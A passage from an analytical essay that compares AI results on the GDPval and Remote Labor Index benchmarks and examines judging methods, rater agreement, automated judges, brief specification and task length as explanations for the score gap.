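| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.25% | 15 |

The choice of models doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5's own scores on the two evaluations differ by 37 percentage points. The gap is larger for the newer models, reaching 79 points for GPT-5.5.

The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 shows the disagreement most clearly. On GDPval, GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons, while GPT-5.2 won or tied most of them. On the index, GPT-5.2 passed two more projects than GPT-5, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI's improvements between the two models helped a great deal with GDPval's reports and spreadsheets but hardly at all with successfully completing freelance projects.

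GPT-5.2's freelance work may still have improved more than its score did. The Remote Labor Index passes or fails each project as a whole, so an agent can produce a better 3D model, a smoother video and a more accurate floor plan without passing any of the three projects. GDPval also has a threshold, but models were already close to it in 2025, so a moderate improvement could turn many narrow losses into wins or ties. Most deliverables on the index were far below its threshold, so the same improvement would have turned very few failures into passes.

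The table compares results from the same model but does not control for tools, time or reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 attempted the freelance projects with a full Linux desktop and a second agent to criticise its work, and still passed only 15 of them.

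## What the judges are asked and how far they agree

Differences in how strictly judges mark the work could explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but the two headline measures have the same form. The Remote Labor Index's automation rate, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, is also the probability of a win or tie against the human baseline.

The two teams combine the verdicts differently. OpenAI averages individual comparisons, so an AI that wins four of the nine comparisons on a task gets 44% of the credit for it. The Remote Labor Index uses a majority vote, so a project that only one of three evaluators accepts gets no credit. A majority vote can make a low score lower. If each evaluator had an independent 10% chance of accepting any project, averaging their votes would give a score of 10%, but only 2.8% of projects would win a majority. The size of this effect depends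 on how often the evaluators disagreed.

### What the judges know

OpenAI's experts see unlabelled deliverables, although the writing style sometimes reveals which one is the AI's. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index always know which deliverable is the professional's, because they use it as the reference. Their training also covers common AI faults, such as unreadable text in pictures or image-generator output where the brief calls for vector graphics. They may therefore look harder at the AI's work and reject deliverables that a blind judge would accept.

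To guard against unfairness, Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to apply a "zone of acceptable error", which allows the AI's deliverable to have small flaws or lack something minor if the human's does too. In a few projects, the professional had added features that the brief does not mention, and the researchers included a note telling evaluators to ignore them.

Many of the faults would have been just as visible to a blind judge. In roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. These figures overlap because a deliverable could have several faults. Judgments of poor quality are more open to bias, but some of that work was very poor, including childlike drawings made of basic geometric shapes. For the labels to explain GPT-5's 37-point gap between the two tests, evaluators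 would have had to reject more than a third of all projects just because they knew an AI had made them. That seems very unlikely, although only a blind regrading of the same deliverables could measure the bias.

The judges' expertise differs too. GDPval's judges come from the task's own occupation. For the index, Mazeika and colleagues used "trained workers and subject experts", who learned the procedure from videos and written instructions. An evaluator who is not an architect may miss a mistake in a floor plan that an architect would notice. Less expertise would therefore tend to raise the automation rate, so it is unlikely to explain why the index's rate is low.

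### Better than the professional, or good enough for the client

GDPval's judges say whether they prefer the AI's deliverable or the professional's, so a fully usable AI deliverable still loses if the professional's is a little better. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. This sounds like a lower bar, since clients often accept work that isn't the best available.

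None of the Remote Labor Index's three verdicts exactly fits work that is acceptable but slightly worse than the professional's. Evaluators are trained to focus on the client's point of view, so they probably pass most such work, but one who reads the scale strictly could fail it because it is worse than the professional's.

Patwardhan and colleagues took the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's and asked other experts from the same occupations how bad they were. About 48% of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning usable but weaker than the human version. About 29% were "bad", meaning not fit for use, or "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, as in a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The "catastrophic" ratings alone made up about 3% of the total. In the other 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first and thought GPT-5's work was better.

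These figures allow a rough estimate of GPT-5's score if the standard had been usable work. It won or tied 39% of comparisons and lost 61%, and about 71% of the losing work was usable:

usable share = 39% + (61% × 0.71) ≈ 82%

By this standard, the gap between GPT-5's two scores grows from 37 percentage points to about 80. If the index's evaluators do apply the lower bar of whether a client would accept the work, the disagreement between the tests is harder to explain.

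The estimate assumes that the re-rated deliverables are typical of GPT-5's losses and that everything that won or tied was usable. The second assumption is a little generous, because an unusable deliverable can still beat a professional's poor work. But even if the work that won or tied had been unusable as often as the work that lost, 71% of GPT-5's deliverables would have been usable.

A bigger worry is what the experts meant by "acceptable". Patwardhan and colleagues gave them only extreme examples of bad work, such as rambling nonsense and incoherent answers. An expert might have called a coherent report with a serious omission "acceptable but subpar", while a paying client would have sent it back. If clients refused half of the work in that category, the usable share would fall to about 68%. If they refused all of it, GPT-5 would still have its original 39%, plus however many of the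 losses reversed by the second expert one chooses to count.

The strict reading of the index's scale, under which a deliverable must match the professional's and also satisfy a client, doesn't explain the gap either. For GPT-5's GDPval score to fall from 39% to 1.7%, clients would have to reject about 96% of the work that experts had rated at least as good as a professional's. The pass mark therefore can't account for much of the difference, whether the index's is lower than GDPval's, about the same or somewhat higher.

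### How often human judges agree

To measure agreement on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a number: 1 if the expert prefers the AI deliverable, 0 if the expert prefers the human one and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts' verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same AI deliverable,

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Matching verdicts count as full agreement, opposite verdicts as none, and a tie paired with a preference as half. Agreement averaged 70.8%. Since ties were rare in 2025, nearly three in ten pairs of experts chose opposite winners.

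That much disagreement can help a weak model, because random errors pull its win rate towards 50%. As a rough model, if every comparison has a right answer and each expert gets it wrong with the same probability, agreement of 70.8% implies an error rate of about 18%, and GPT-5's 39% implies a true rate of about 33%. Random errors would then explain perhaps 6 points of a 37-point gap. Some of the disagreement will be legitimate differences of taste, so this only indicates the scale of the effect.

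The Remote Labor Index has a much higher agreement figure, 94.4%, which Scale Labs presents as evidence of reliability. Mazeika and colleagues don't give a formula for it. They compare a related figure, for agreement on a three-way choice, with "random chance of 33.0%", which suggests that they count matching verdicts without correcting for chance.

Such a correction is essential when nearly everything fails. Suppose two evaluators never open the files and each passes 2.5% of projects at random. They both pass a project with probability 0.025² and both fail it with probability 0.975², so

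chance agreement = 0.025² + 0.975² ≈ 95.1%

This is slightly higher than the real evaluators' 94.4%. Two evaluators who failed every project would agree 100% of the time. Scale Labs' description also leaves open the possibility that the 94.4% measures how often individual evaluators matched the majority verdict. By that measure, the same random evaluators would score 97.6%. The real evaluators were surely not guessing, and the authors' manual check of every pass is better evidence of that. But the 94.4% by itself is almost no evidence of how well they could recognise acceptable work.

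The figure is more useful for estimating the most that disagreement could have lowered the score. If 94.4% is agreement between pairs, 5.6% of pairs disagreed. When three evaluators split on a project, two of the three pairs disagree, so they split on about 8.4% of projects. If one favourable vote had been enough to pass, Manus's score would have risen from 2.5% to at most about 11%. Averaging the votes, as OpenAI does, would have added no more than 2.8 points. These estimates assume that evaluators split on Manus's work about as often as on the other agents' work, and they leave out any passes that the authors overturned in their check.

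The index's Elo comparisons, which allow ties, are a fairer test of the evaluators because no single answer makes up most of the judgments. Evaluators gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and opposite answers 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, only one evaluator chose a tie. With half credit for those cases, as in OpenAI's formula, agreement is 75.5%. The table compares the three kinds of judgment. For GDPval, the chance figure is an average over the five models whose exact win rates are known, ignoring ties. For the Elo comparisons, it assumes the three answers are equally likely.

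| Judgment | Observed agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: AI or human deliverable | 70.8% | about 59% |
| Remote Labor Index: pass or fail | 94.4% | about 95% |
| Remote Labor Index: one AI or another | 75.5% | about 56% |

The two groups of judges look fairly similar on the comparable measures. The difference between 71% and 94% is mostly because so few projects passed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as AI work improves, and chance agreement will fall too. At Fable 5's pass rate of 15.8%, random verdicts would match only about 73% of the time, so agreement above 90% would be impressive.

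### Why automated judges are less reliable than they look

Human grading is slow and expensive, so both teams tried to automate it. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI based GDPval's automated judge on GPT-5. They give it the brief, the input files, two deliverables and a rubric written and checked by experts, and it picks the better deliverable. Its choice matches that of human experts 65.7% of the time, only about 5 percentage points below the rate at which experts agree with each other.

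But chance alone would give about 59% agreement. The experts beat that by 12 points and the automated judge by 7, a little more than half as much. The automated judge also agrees with experts less on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier findings that AI models tend to favour their own output. It cannot grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because it has no internet access and others because it can run only Python code or struggles with sounds other than speech.

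An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge's errors tend to favour the AI. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, the average score can still be accurate, but errors mostly in the AI's favour will inflate it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of business cases, automated scores fell within 10 percentage points of a human's in 40% of cases, close to the 46.7% for pairs of human graders. Yet the automated scores were on average 6.4 points higher than the human ones.

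The errors were much larger on freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety used a frontier agent as the judge, and it opens both deliverables in real applications. This judge overrated both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, although the researchers had tuned its pass threshold to match the 3.3% rate at which human judges passed work from four earlier agents.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
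|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, the automated rate works out to 43 of the 240 projects and the human rate to 15. So at least 28 of the judge's 43 passes were wrong, and more if it also rejected some of the 15 projects that people accepted. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the judge's 45 passes were wrong.

The Center for AI Safety explains that inspecting a deliverable takes the same skills as making one. The judge has to operate 3D or video software and notice what a client would notice, and agents are still bad at this. An agent that can't properly examine a 3D model is likely to be misled by an attractive picture of it, as with GPT-5.5's substituted bathroom render.

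The calibration method probably made the problem worse. It matched the judge's overall pass rate on earlier agents to the human evaluators' rate, but the judge could have reached that rate by passing different projects. The earlier agents' work also failed so often and so obviously that even a poor judge could reject most of it. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, and more of their remaining faults are in parts of the work the judge doesn't check. A threshold that suited the old mix of faults will then pass too much of the new work. The same could happen with each new generation of models, so researchers would have to keep checking the judge against people, which is the expense they wanted to avoid.

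Automated judges agree with people more often when the question is narrower. *MKA* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks with many visual files, grades each deliverable on separate pass-or-fail criteria. Using GDPval's agreement measure on these criteria, it reports 99.8% agreement between human raters and 96.2% between humans and the automated judge. The judge's verdict therefore differed from a person's 3.8% of the time, about 19 times as often as two people's verdicts differed. Some of the judge's errors came from reading the code of an interactive deliverable without running it, a milder form of the same weakness. High agreement on separate criteria also doesn't show whether a client would accept the whole deliverable.

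Ranking models is also easier than setting a pass mark. The Center for AI Safety's judge put both new models well above the older ones, and its ranking correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order. With so few models, this mainly shows that the judge could tell a new generation from an old one. The judge could still be a cheap way to track progress between rounds of human evaluation.

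Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval only ranks AI models against each other. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares deliverables in pairs, and the scale is set by giving one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1,600. In November 2026, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These differences are well within the margins of error of about 25 points. Because the scale isn't set relative to human work, a rating of 1,866 can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate against professionals.

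## How completely the task is specified

A common explanation for the gap is that GDPval gives the AI everything it needs, while freelance clients leave much of it out. Transformer concluded from GDPval that AI can already handle discrete, well-defined projects when all the necessary context fits in a text prompt. If freelance projects lacked that context, GPT-5 could do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index even if the work were equally hard.

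A job's specification is what the worker learns about the job from the brief and the input files. A complete specification covers what to produce, which inputs and method to use, and what format and standard the work must meet. The table marks these elements in GDPval's golf-club task and in a Remote Labor Index project where the client wants animations to advertise a new earbud design.

| Element | Golf-club procedure (GDPval) | Earbud animations (Remote Labor Index) |
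|---|---|---|
| Product | A procedure for entering reservations | Five short clips, plus 3D models of the earbuds and case |
| Inputs | Two Word files, with the steps and the screenshots | Five pictures of the earbuds, battery and case |
| Method | Mostly settled by the two files | Not stated |
| Format | PDF for print and screen | MP4 for the clips, FBX or similar for the models |
| Standard | Easy to follow, professionally branded | "High-quality", "engaging", fit for marketing |

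The golf-club brief leaves the worker little to decide. The earbud project requires five clips, but its brief lists only four features to show (the silicone tips, the replaceable battery, the charging case and the left and right markings), so the worker has to choose a subject for the fifth. The brief also doesn't specify the clip length, resolution or background. GPT-5 attempted this project and failed.

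These two briefs fit the common explanation, but other freelance briefs do not. An apartment project in the index requires three bathroom designs, each with a board of finishes, a 3D source file with textures, and at least three views of at least 1,200 pixels on the long edge. It also requires six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, and four technical plans for the chosen layout. This brief is far more exact than the golf-club one. Meanwhile, Manus succeeded on a project that, in Mazeika and colleagues' summary, asked for little more than two fun Halloween adverts with the client's recipe pictures and discount code. A few examples can't establish an average, but they show that freelance briefs are not all vague and that agents sometimes pass the loose ones and fail the detailed ones.

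### Both teams screened their briefs

The experts who graded GDPval also rated its instructions, and considered 89% of the gold-subset tasks well-specified, 8% underspecified and 3% overspecified. "Well-specified" meant that the instructions closely matched the clarity and detail expected in real work, so by this measure GDPval's briefs are not unusually generous. Yet the GDPval paper lists precise specification among the benchmark's limitations, because real workers often have to find out the context and decide what to work on. The two findings are compatible because a manager's instructions may be no longer than a GDPval brief, but the employee also knows the company, its customers and last year's version of the report.

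For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues required every brief and its input files to be "complete and sufficient", with no need for outside information. When a sample had gaps, they asked the freelancer for clarification or missing files. They also excluded work that inherently requires contact with the client, such as tutoring. So missing information can't fully explain the low scores unless the screening failed for almost every project.

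The Remote Labor Index's check may have missed gaps in some briefs. Mazeika and colleagues reason that the briefs must be sufficient because the professionals who did the work supplied them. But a freelancer may have asked the client several questions during the job and forgotten years later which answers mattered. The paper does not report what contact the freelancers had with their clients. GDPval's check was somewhat stronger because it relied on a second person from the occupation.

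### What happened when OpenAI shortened the briefs

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of specification by rewriting GDPval's briefs without some of the guidance, such as where to find particular data in the input files, how to approach the problem and how to format the deliverable. The new briefs averaged 42% of the original length, measured in tokens. Human experts graded GPT-5's work on the shortened tasks. GPT-5 did worse than with the full briefs, and it struggled especially to work out the context.

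The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the drop than for its size. The paper gives the win rates only in a chart, and neither is comparable with GPT-5's published 39.0% because the experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset. The experiment also tested only GPT-5, and newer models may be better at finding context themselves.

A shortened GDPval brief also differs somewhat from a vague client's request, because the model can find some of the missing information itself. If the brief omits which sheet of a spreadsheet holds the prices, for example, the model can look through the sheets. Other omitted details, such as formatting expectations, could not be found this way, so the model had to rely on its sense of what a professional would do. The paper also describes no human attempts at the shortened tasks. Professionals given the same short briefs would probably have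 done worse too, so the drop does not measure how much better people are than GPT-5 at handling ambiguity.

Even so, the loss of guidance is unlikely to explain the gap. Shorter briefs would have had to turn nearly all of GPT-5's wins and ties into losses to bring it down to its Remote Labor Index score. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the result only as worse performance, which would be an odd way to report such a large drop.

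### Missing facts, unstated standards and missing revisions

People who call freelance work underspecified may mean that a necessary fact is missing, that the client never wrote down the standard, or that the AI had no chance to revise its work. These problems differ in their remedies and in the evidence on them.

A fact is missing when the worker needs it and cannot find it or work it out. It would be missing, for example, if the earbud client had something particular in mind for the fifth clip. But in most of the failures that Mazeika and colleagues describe, the agents had the information and did not follow it. For example, they produced floor plans that did not match the client's sketches. The same is true of GPT-5.5's bathroom render. It seems to come from the apartment project, and that brief explicitly asked for a textured 3D file.

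An unstated standard is a requirement that clients leave out because they expect any professional to know it. A client who orders several pictures of a house does not usually add that they must all show the same house. But agents submitted sets in which the house changed from view to view, and 14.8% of the AI deliverables had inconsistencies of some kind. The crude prongs on Fable 5's ring also failed an unstated standard, because any jeweller knows that the stone should look secure.

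This second problem may not be about specification. Knowing the standards of a trade is part of being good at it, so an AI that needs them spelled out is less capable than a professional who doesn't. An AI has a better excuse for failing when only the judge knows the requirement. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes such a case in a benchmark of software bugs, where some tests were underspecified. Models that had seen the problems during training were more likely to pass because they had extra information needed to pass those tests. The Remote Labor Index is partly protected against this because its evaluators ignore features of the human deliverable that the brief didn't mention.

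Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI also tried writing some standards down. They gave GPT-5 general instructions to make charts large enough to read, use fonts available on every computer, and check each page for overlapping or cut-off text. Its win rate on GDPval rose by 5 percentage points, although they improved the scaffold at the same time. Even all 5 points would be a small part of a 37-point gap. Instructions may help even less with 3D models and animation, where an agent may be unable to produce professional-looking work even when told to.

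The third problem is the lack of revision. A freelancer can send a draft, hear that the logo is too small and send a better version. If that happened in the original jobs, the reference deliverable went through several rounds of client feedback, while the AI gets only one submission. Revision could fix many failures that a fuller brief would not prevent, because a client would notice at once that a file was empty or a video was too short.

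GDPval doesn't let the AI revise its work after feedback either, so the lack of revision can explain the difference between the tests only if it hurts the AI more on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. That is plausible for visual work, where clients often discover what they want by seeing a draft. But GDPval's human experts also had help, because they revised each task several times in response to reviewers' comments before it entered the benchmark.

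### Giving agents someone to ask

The Remote Labor Index's prompts include the instruction "Do not ask any questions", so an agent that noticed a gap in the brief had to guess. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents use permission to ask questions. They work at Scale AI, one of the index's two publishers.

Human annotators created three to five gaps, which the paper calls blockers, in each of 300 tasks that were originally well specified. Half the tasks are in software engineering and half are in SQL, the language for querying databases. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but the instructions don't define "quick". Another is to report statistics on schools in northern California, but the schools named are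 in the south.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague is a language model with a list of the blockers and their answers. It returns the answer if a question is about one of the blockers, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The agent gets three attempts at each task and passes if at least one succeeds. The table compares pass rates when agents have all the information from the start with those when they have to ask for what is missing.

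| Model | SQL: full information | SQL: may ask | Software: full information | Software: may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Part of this drop results from how the tasks were selected and scored. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent that resolved each blocker 61% of the time would clear all four blockers in a task only about 14% of the time in a single attempt. The agents' small gain from being able to ask is more informative than the drop.

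To measure the quality of the asking, Trinh and colleagues combine recall, the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve, with precision, the share of its questions that are relevant:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for a score of 14.5%, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. The GPT models mostly asked too little. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14.0% of the SQL blockers, compared with 61.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. No model resolved half of the software blockers. These agents tended to settle on a plausible interpretation and carry on.

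The simulated colleague is less helpful than many real clients, who might answer a badly phrased question or mention something the agent hadn't thought to ask. Agents' weakness at asking questions may also be temporary. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, it passed more tasks, and the gains carried over between SQL and software tasks.

In another of their experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the SQL blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could only read the task description and ask questions. Many gaps in a task description become visible only once the work has begun. The Remote Labor Index's reviewers may have missed some gaps in the freelance briefs for the same reason, since reading a brief is much quicker than doing the job.

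Feedback on a draft is easier for an agent to use, because the agent doesn't first have to recognise what it doesn't know. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of jobs from Upwork, includes such feedback. Experts write the rubrics, evaluate the agents' work and give feedback, so researchers can study how agents respond to comments as well as how they perform unaided. An improvement after feedback would still need careful interpretation, because a single comment can supply a missing fact, reveal a standard and point out a careless mistake, and some of the credit for the better version belongs to the expert who wrote the comment.

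### How much of the gap specification can carry

HiL-Bench shows that missing facts can produce a gap this large. When agents lacked some facts but were allowed to ask for them, they succeeded 57% to 98% less often than with full information. But HiL-Bench's annotators removed several essential facts from every task, while the Remote Labor Index tried to include everything essential.

Fable 5's results help to put a rough limit on how much of the gap missing facts can explain. If a brief lacks a fact that nobody could guess, every agent should fail the project. Fable 5 passed 38 of the 240 projects, so at least those 38 briefs must have been good enough. On the very pessimistic assumption that all the others were unworkable, and assuming GPT-5's four passes were among those 38, its pass rate on workable projects would be 10.5%. If it had done equally well on the rest with complete briefs,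 missing facts would explain about 9 of the 37 points between its two scores. The true figure is probably much lower, because many of the failures had obvious causes unrelated to missing facts.

For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 15 out of 38, or 39.5%, so missing facts could explain up to 33 of its 79 points. This limit is looser, but it also assumes, implausibly, that 202 of the 240 briefs were unworkable.

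Revision has no comparable limit. To raise GPT-5's freelance score to its GDPval level, feedback alone would have to fix about 38% of the projects that GPT-5 failed. For GPT-5.5, the figure is about 84%. Even that would overstate how much feedback contributes to the gap, because it would presumably raise the GDPval scores too. On the present evidence, incomplete briefs probably explain only a few points of GPT-5's 37-point gap, and unstated standards probably explain a few more if they count as specification rather than skill.

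## Length and size of the task

Remote Labor Index projects take people longer than GDPval tasks do, so length is a possible reason AI scores lower on the Index. The difference in length depends on which figures one compares.

| Human hours per task | GDPval, gold subset | GDPval, full set | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.0 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| Mean | 9.5 | 8.6 | 28.9 |
| Longest | 100 | 605 | 450 |

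The median freelance project takes 2.3 times as long as the median gold-subset task, and the ratio of the means is three. The two sets overlap a good deal in length, since a quarter of the gold-subset tasks take ten hours or more.

Patwardhan and colleagues also give GDPval's average as 7 hours. Their cost analysis gives a more exact 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, for the same 220 tasks that average 9.5 hours in their summary table. They don't explain the difference, but the cost analysis uses times reported by the people who wrote the tasks, while the 9.5 hours may be an average of estimates from all the experts who rated each task.

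Both benchmarks rely on self-reported times. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, GDPval's experts reported how long the work had taken them, and reviewers corrected errors. Brand and Burnham instead write that OpenAI estimated the times by having experts complete the tasks. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index often rounded their hours, and when they gave a range, Mazeika and colleagues used the midpoint. Only 84% of the projects have a time. Brand and Burnham think these times are fairly realistic because they correlate with the projects' costs at 0.785 on a logarithmic scale. But the same person usually supplied both numbers, and a freelancer who had forgotten the hours may have worked them out from the cost.

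### Why longer work should be harder

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI progress by task length. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, so GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a software engineer 4 minutes.

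Longer tasks should be harder because they have more steps, and any step can go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job, then for a job of n steps

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that is right 99% of the time would finish 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 200 steps only 13% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so METR doesn't assume this formula. It fits a curve to each agent's results:

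log(odds of success) = α − β × log₂(human time)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the human time divides the odds by the same factor. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the right-hand side equals zero.

METR's evidence comes mainly from software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The current plot, which runs to Claude Mythos in May 2026, still shows exponential growth. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the current suite has 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering environments and 66 software actions that take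 less than a minute. METR typically times about four engineers on each task, but for 29% of the tasks it uses a value supplied by an expert instead.

Even in software, the time a task takes a human doesn't consistently predict how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rises steadily with length outside that range.

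### How much length could lower a score

Suppose that an AI's chance of success halves with each fixed stretch of work. If Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% on GDPval is its success rate at the median length of 5 hours, the chance must halve every 4.7 hours. For the index's median of 11.5 hours, the prediction is then

0.5^(11.5 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 18%

This is a large drop, but 18% is still about seven times the 2.5% that the best agent achieved in 2025.

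The calculation uses the median length for every task in a benchmark, and the result changes a great deal with a different summary figure.

| Lengths used | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Predicted success on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages as usually quoted | 7 hours | 29 hours | 5% |
| Means from the papers' statistics | 9.5 hours | 28.9 hours | 10% |
| Medians | 5 hours | 11.5 hours | 18% |
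| Whole distributions | 0.5 to 100 hours | up to 450 hours | about 29% |

The averages of 7 and 29 hours exaggerate the effect of length, making it appear to explain nearly the whole gap. A few enormous projects pull up the index's average, but each counts as at most one failure. The last row avoids this by averaging the predicted success over short and long tasks. It assumes that the lengths in both benchmarks are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly that shape for their projects, and GDPval's published quartiles fit it well. On that assumption, about a quarter of the freelance projects would take less than 5 hours, and the AI should succeed on more than half of those.

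The same method predicts that GPT-5's score would fall from 39.0% on GDPval to about 23% on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the index, so task length would account for about 16 of the 37 points between its two scores.

Even this may overstate the effect of task length, because GDPval compares the AI's work with a person's. People make mistakes on long jobs too, so the AI's win rate should fall as tasks get longer only if its mistakes build up faster than theirs.

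METR's curve could in principle fall steeply enough to explain the gap. For the success rate to drop from 47.6% at 5 hours to 2.5% at 11.5 hours, the odds of success would have to fall to about a twentieth each time task length doubled. Claude would then win or tie about 95% of comparisons on 2.5-hour GDPval tasks and 4% on 10-hour ones. Patwardhan and colleagues report a steady decline with length, which hardly suggests a drop that steep.

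### Opposite results within the two benchmarks

GDPval's results fit the idea that longer work is harder. Win rates are highest on tasks that take a human up to two hours and decline steadily as that time increases.

The Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by human completion time and plotted the pass rates of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The researchers concluded that the time-horizon model fits their data poorly and kept the automation rate as their main measure.

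They attribute the result to the variety of the work. Transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game is quick for a skilled person but still beyond current models, while digital art or code that would take a person hours can take a model minutes. Brand and Burnham, describing the public projects, similarly suggest that multimedia work takes people a long time mainly because it involves many fiddly details. These details add little to an AI's task when a program can make the same adjustment to a hundred objects at once, but they may add a lot when each one needs a separate visual judgment.

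The flat lines are stronger evidence against length as an explanation than the halving example is. GPT-5.5 seems to pass short freelance projects at roughly its overall rate of 6.25%, although it won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. If length were the main problem, agents should do well on projects about as short as a GDPval task. Cutting every project to five hours of work would probably leave most of the gap between those two rates.

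*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, gives a result between these two. It sorted its tasks by difficulty for people, based on estimated human completion time, and by difficulty for agents, based on the average partial score of five models. Tasks with an average below 0.3 counted as hard for agents.

| Difficulty for people | Share of tasks hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Easy | 44.4% |
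| Medium | 57.4% |
| Hard | 76.3% |

Tasks that take people longer are harder for agents on average, but agents also struggle with nearly half of the easy ones. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to general computer use. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to predict human completion times from models' results. It argues that the assumptions behind METR's attempts to extend its method to other fields become more fragile as benchmarks become more varied and open-ended, and gives GDPval as an example.

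### Could the flat lines be misleading?

The small number of successes is one reason for doubt. Fable 5 passed 38 projects, and if it passed the same share of those with a recorded time, the analysis includes about 32 of its passes. Dividing these among several length groups leaves only a few in each.

That is still enough to reject the simple halving model, in which success halves with each fixed stretch of work. If Fable 5 followed that model and still scored 15.8% overall, nearly all its passes would come from the shorter half of the projects. The longer half would be expected to produce fewer than one pass, compared with about 16 under a flat line.

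A gentler decline is much harder to rule out. If Fable 5's true pass rate were 18% on the shorter half of the projects and 14% on the longer half, its measured pass rate would still be at least as high on the longer half about a quarter of the time, by chance. Testing three models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all attempted the same projects. The 2025 agents passed too few projects for their results to show whether there is such a decline.

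Inaccurate times could also hide a decline. If some projects recorded as 5 hours really took 15, and some recorded as 15 really took 5, the groups become more alike and any slope between them gets flatter. The freelancers' hours may also include messages to the client, waiting or rounds of revision, none of which the AI has to do. METR's human times have less of this problem, because engineers work from the same instructions as the AI. Random errors would only flatten a decline, though, so a real rise would need another explanation.

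A mix of work that varies with task length could provide one. The invented figures below show how this could happen in a benchmark with two kinds of project.

| | Short projects | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI success on coding | 40% | 20% |
| AI success on 3D modelling | 10% | 5% |
| Share of projects that are coding | 20% | 70% |
| Overall success | 16% | 15.5% |

Longer projects are twice as hard within each kind of work, but the overall success rate barely changes because more of the long projects are coding, which has a higher success rate. With a few more coding projects in the long group, the overall success rate would rise with length. The Center for AI Safety's examples are consistent with this, since they compare music transcription with coding rather than short coding jobs with long ones. Its result shows that human time is a poor predictor of success across varied work, but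 length may still matter within one kind of work.

GDPval's decline might not be due to length either, because its longer tasks may come from different occupations or require different kinds of files. To separate the effect of length from that of the kind of work, researchers would need pass rates by length within each kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) encourages researchers to report and use results for individual tasks when they calculate time horizons. Publishing such results for both benchmarks would help here too, although many of the index's groups would be very small because its 240 projects are spread over 23 categories.

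The mix of work matters less for the gap between the benchmarks than it does for the theory. If short freelance projects are hard because they are mostly 3D modelling, their low scores are due to the kind of work, not its length. The 16 points from the halving model are therefore best treated as a generous estimate of the contribution of task length for GPT-5, and the flat lines suggest that the true contribution is much smaller.

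### Many files that have to agree

A project can also be hard because of its scale, meaning how many files and other parts the deliverable has and how many of them have to match. Larger projects often take longer, but some of the index's public projects don't follow this pattern.

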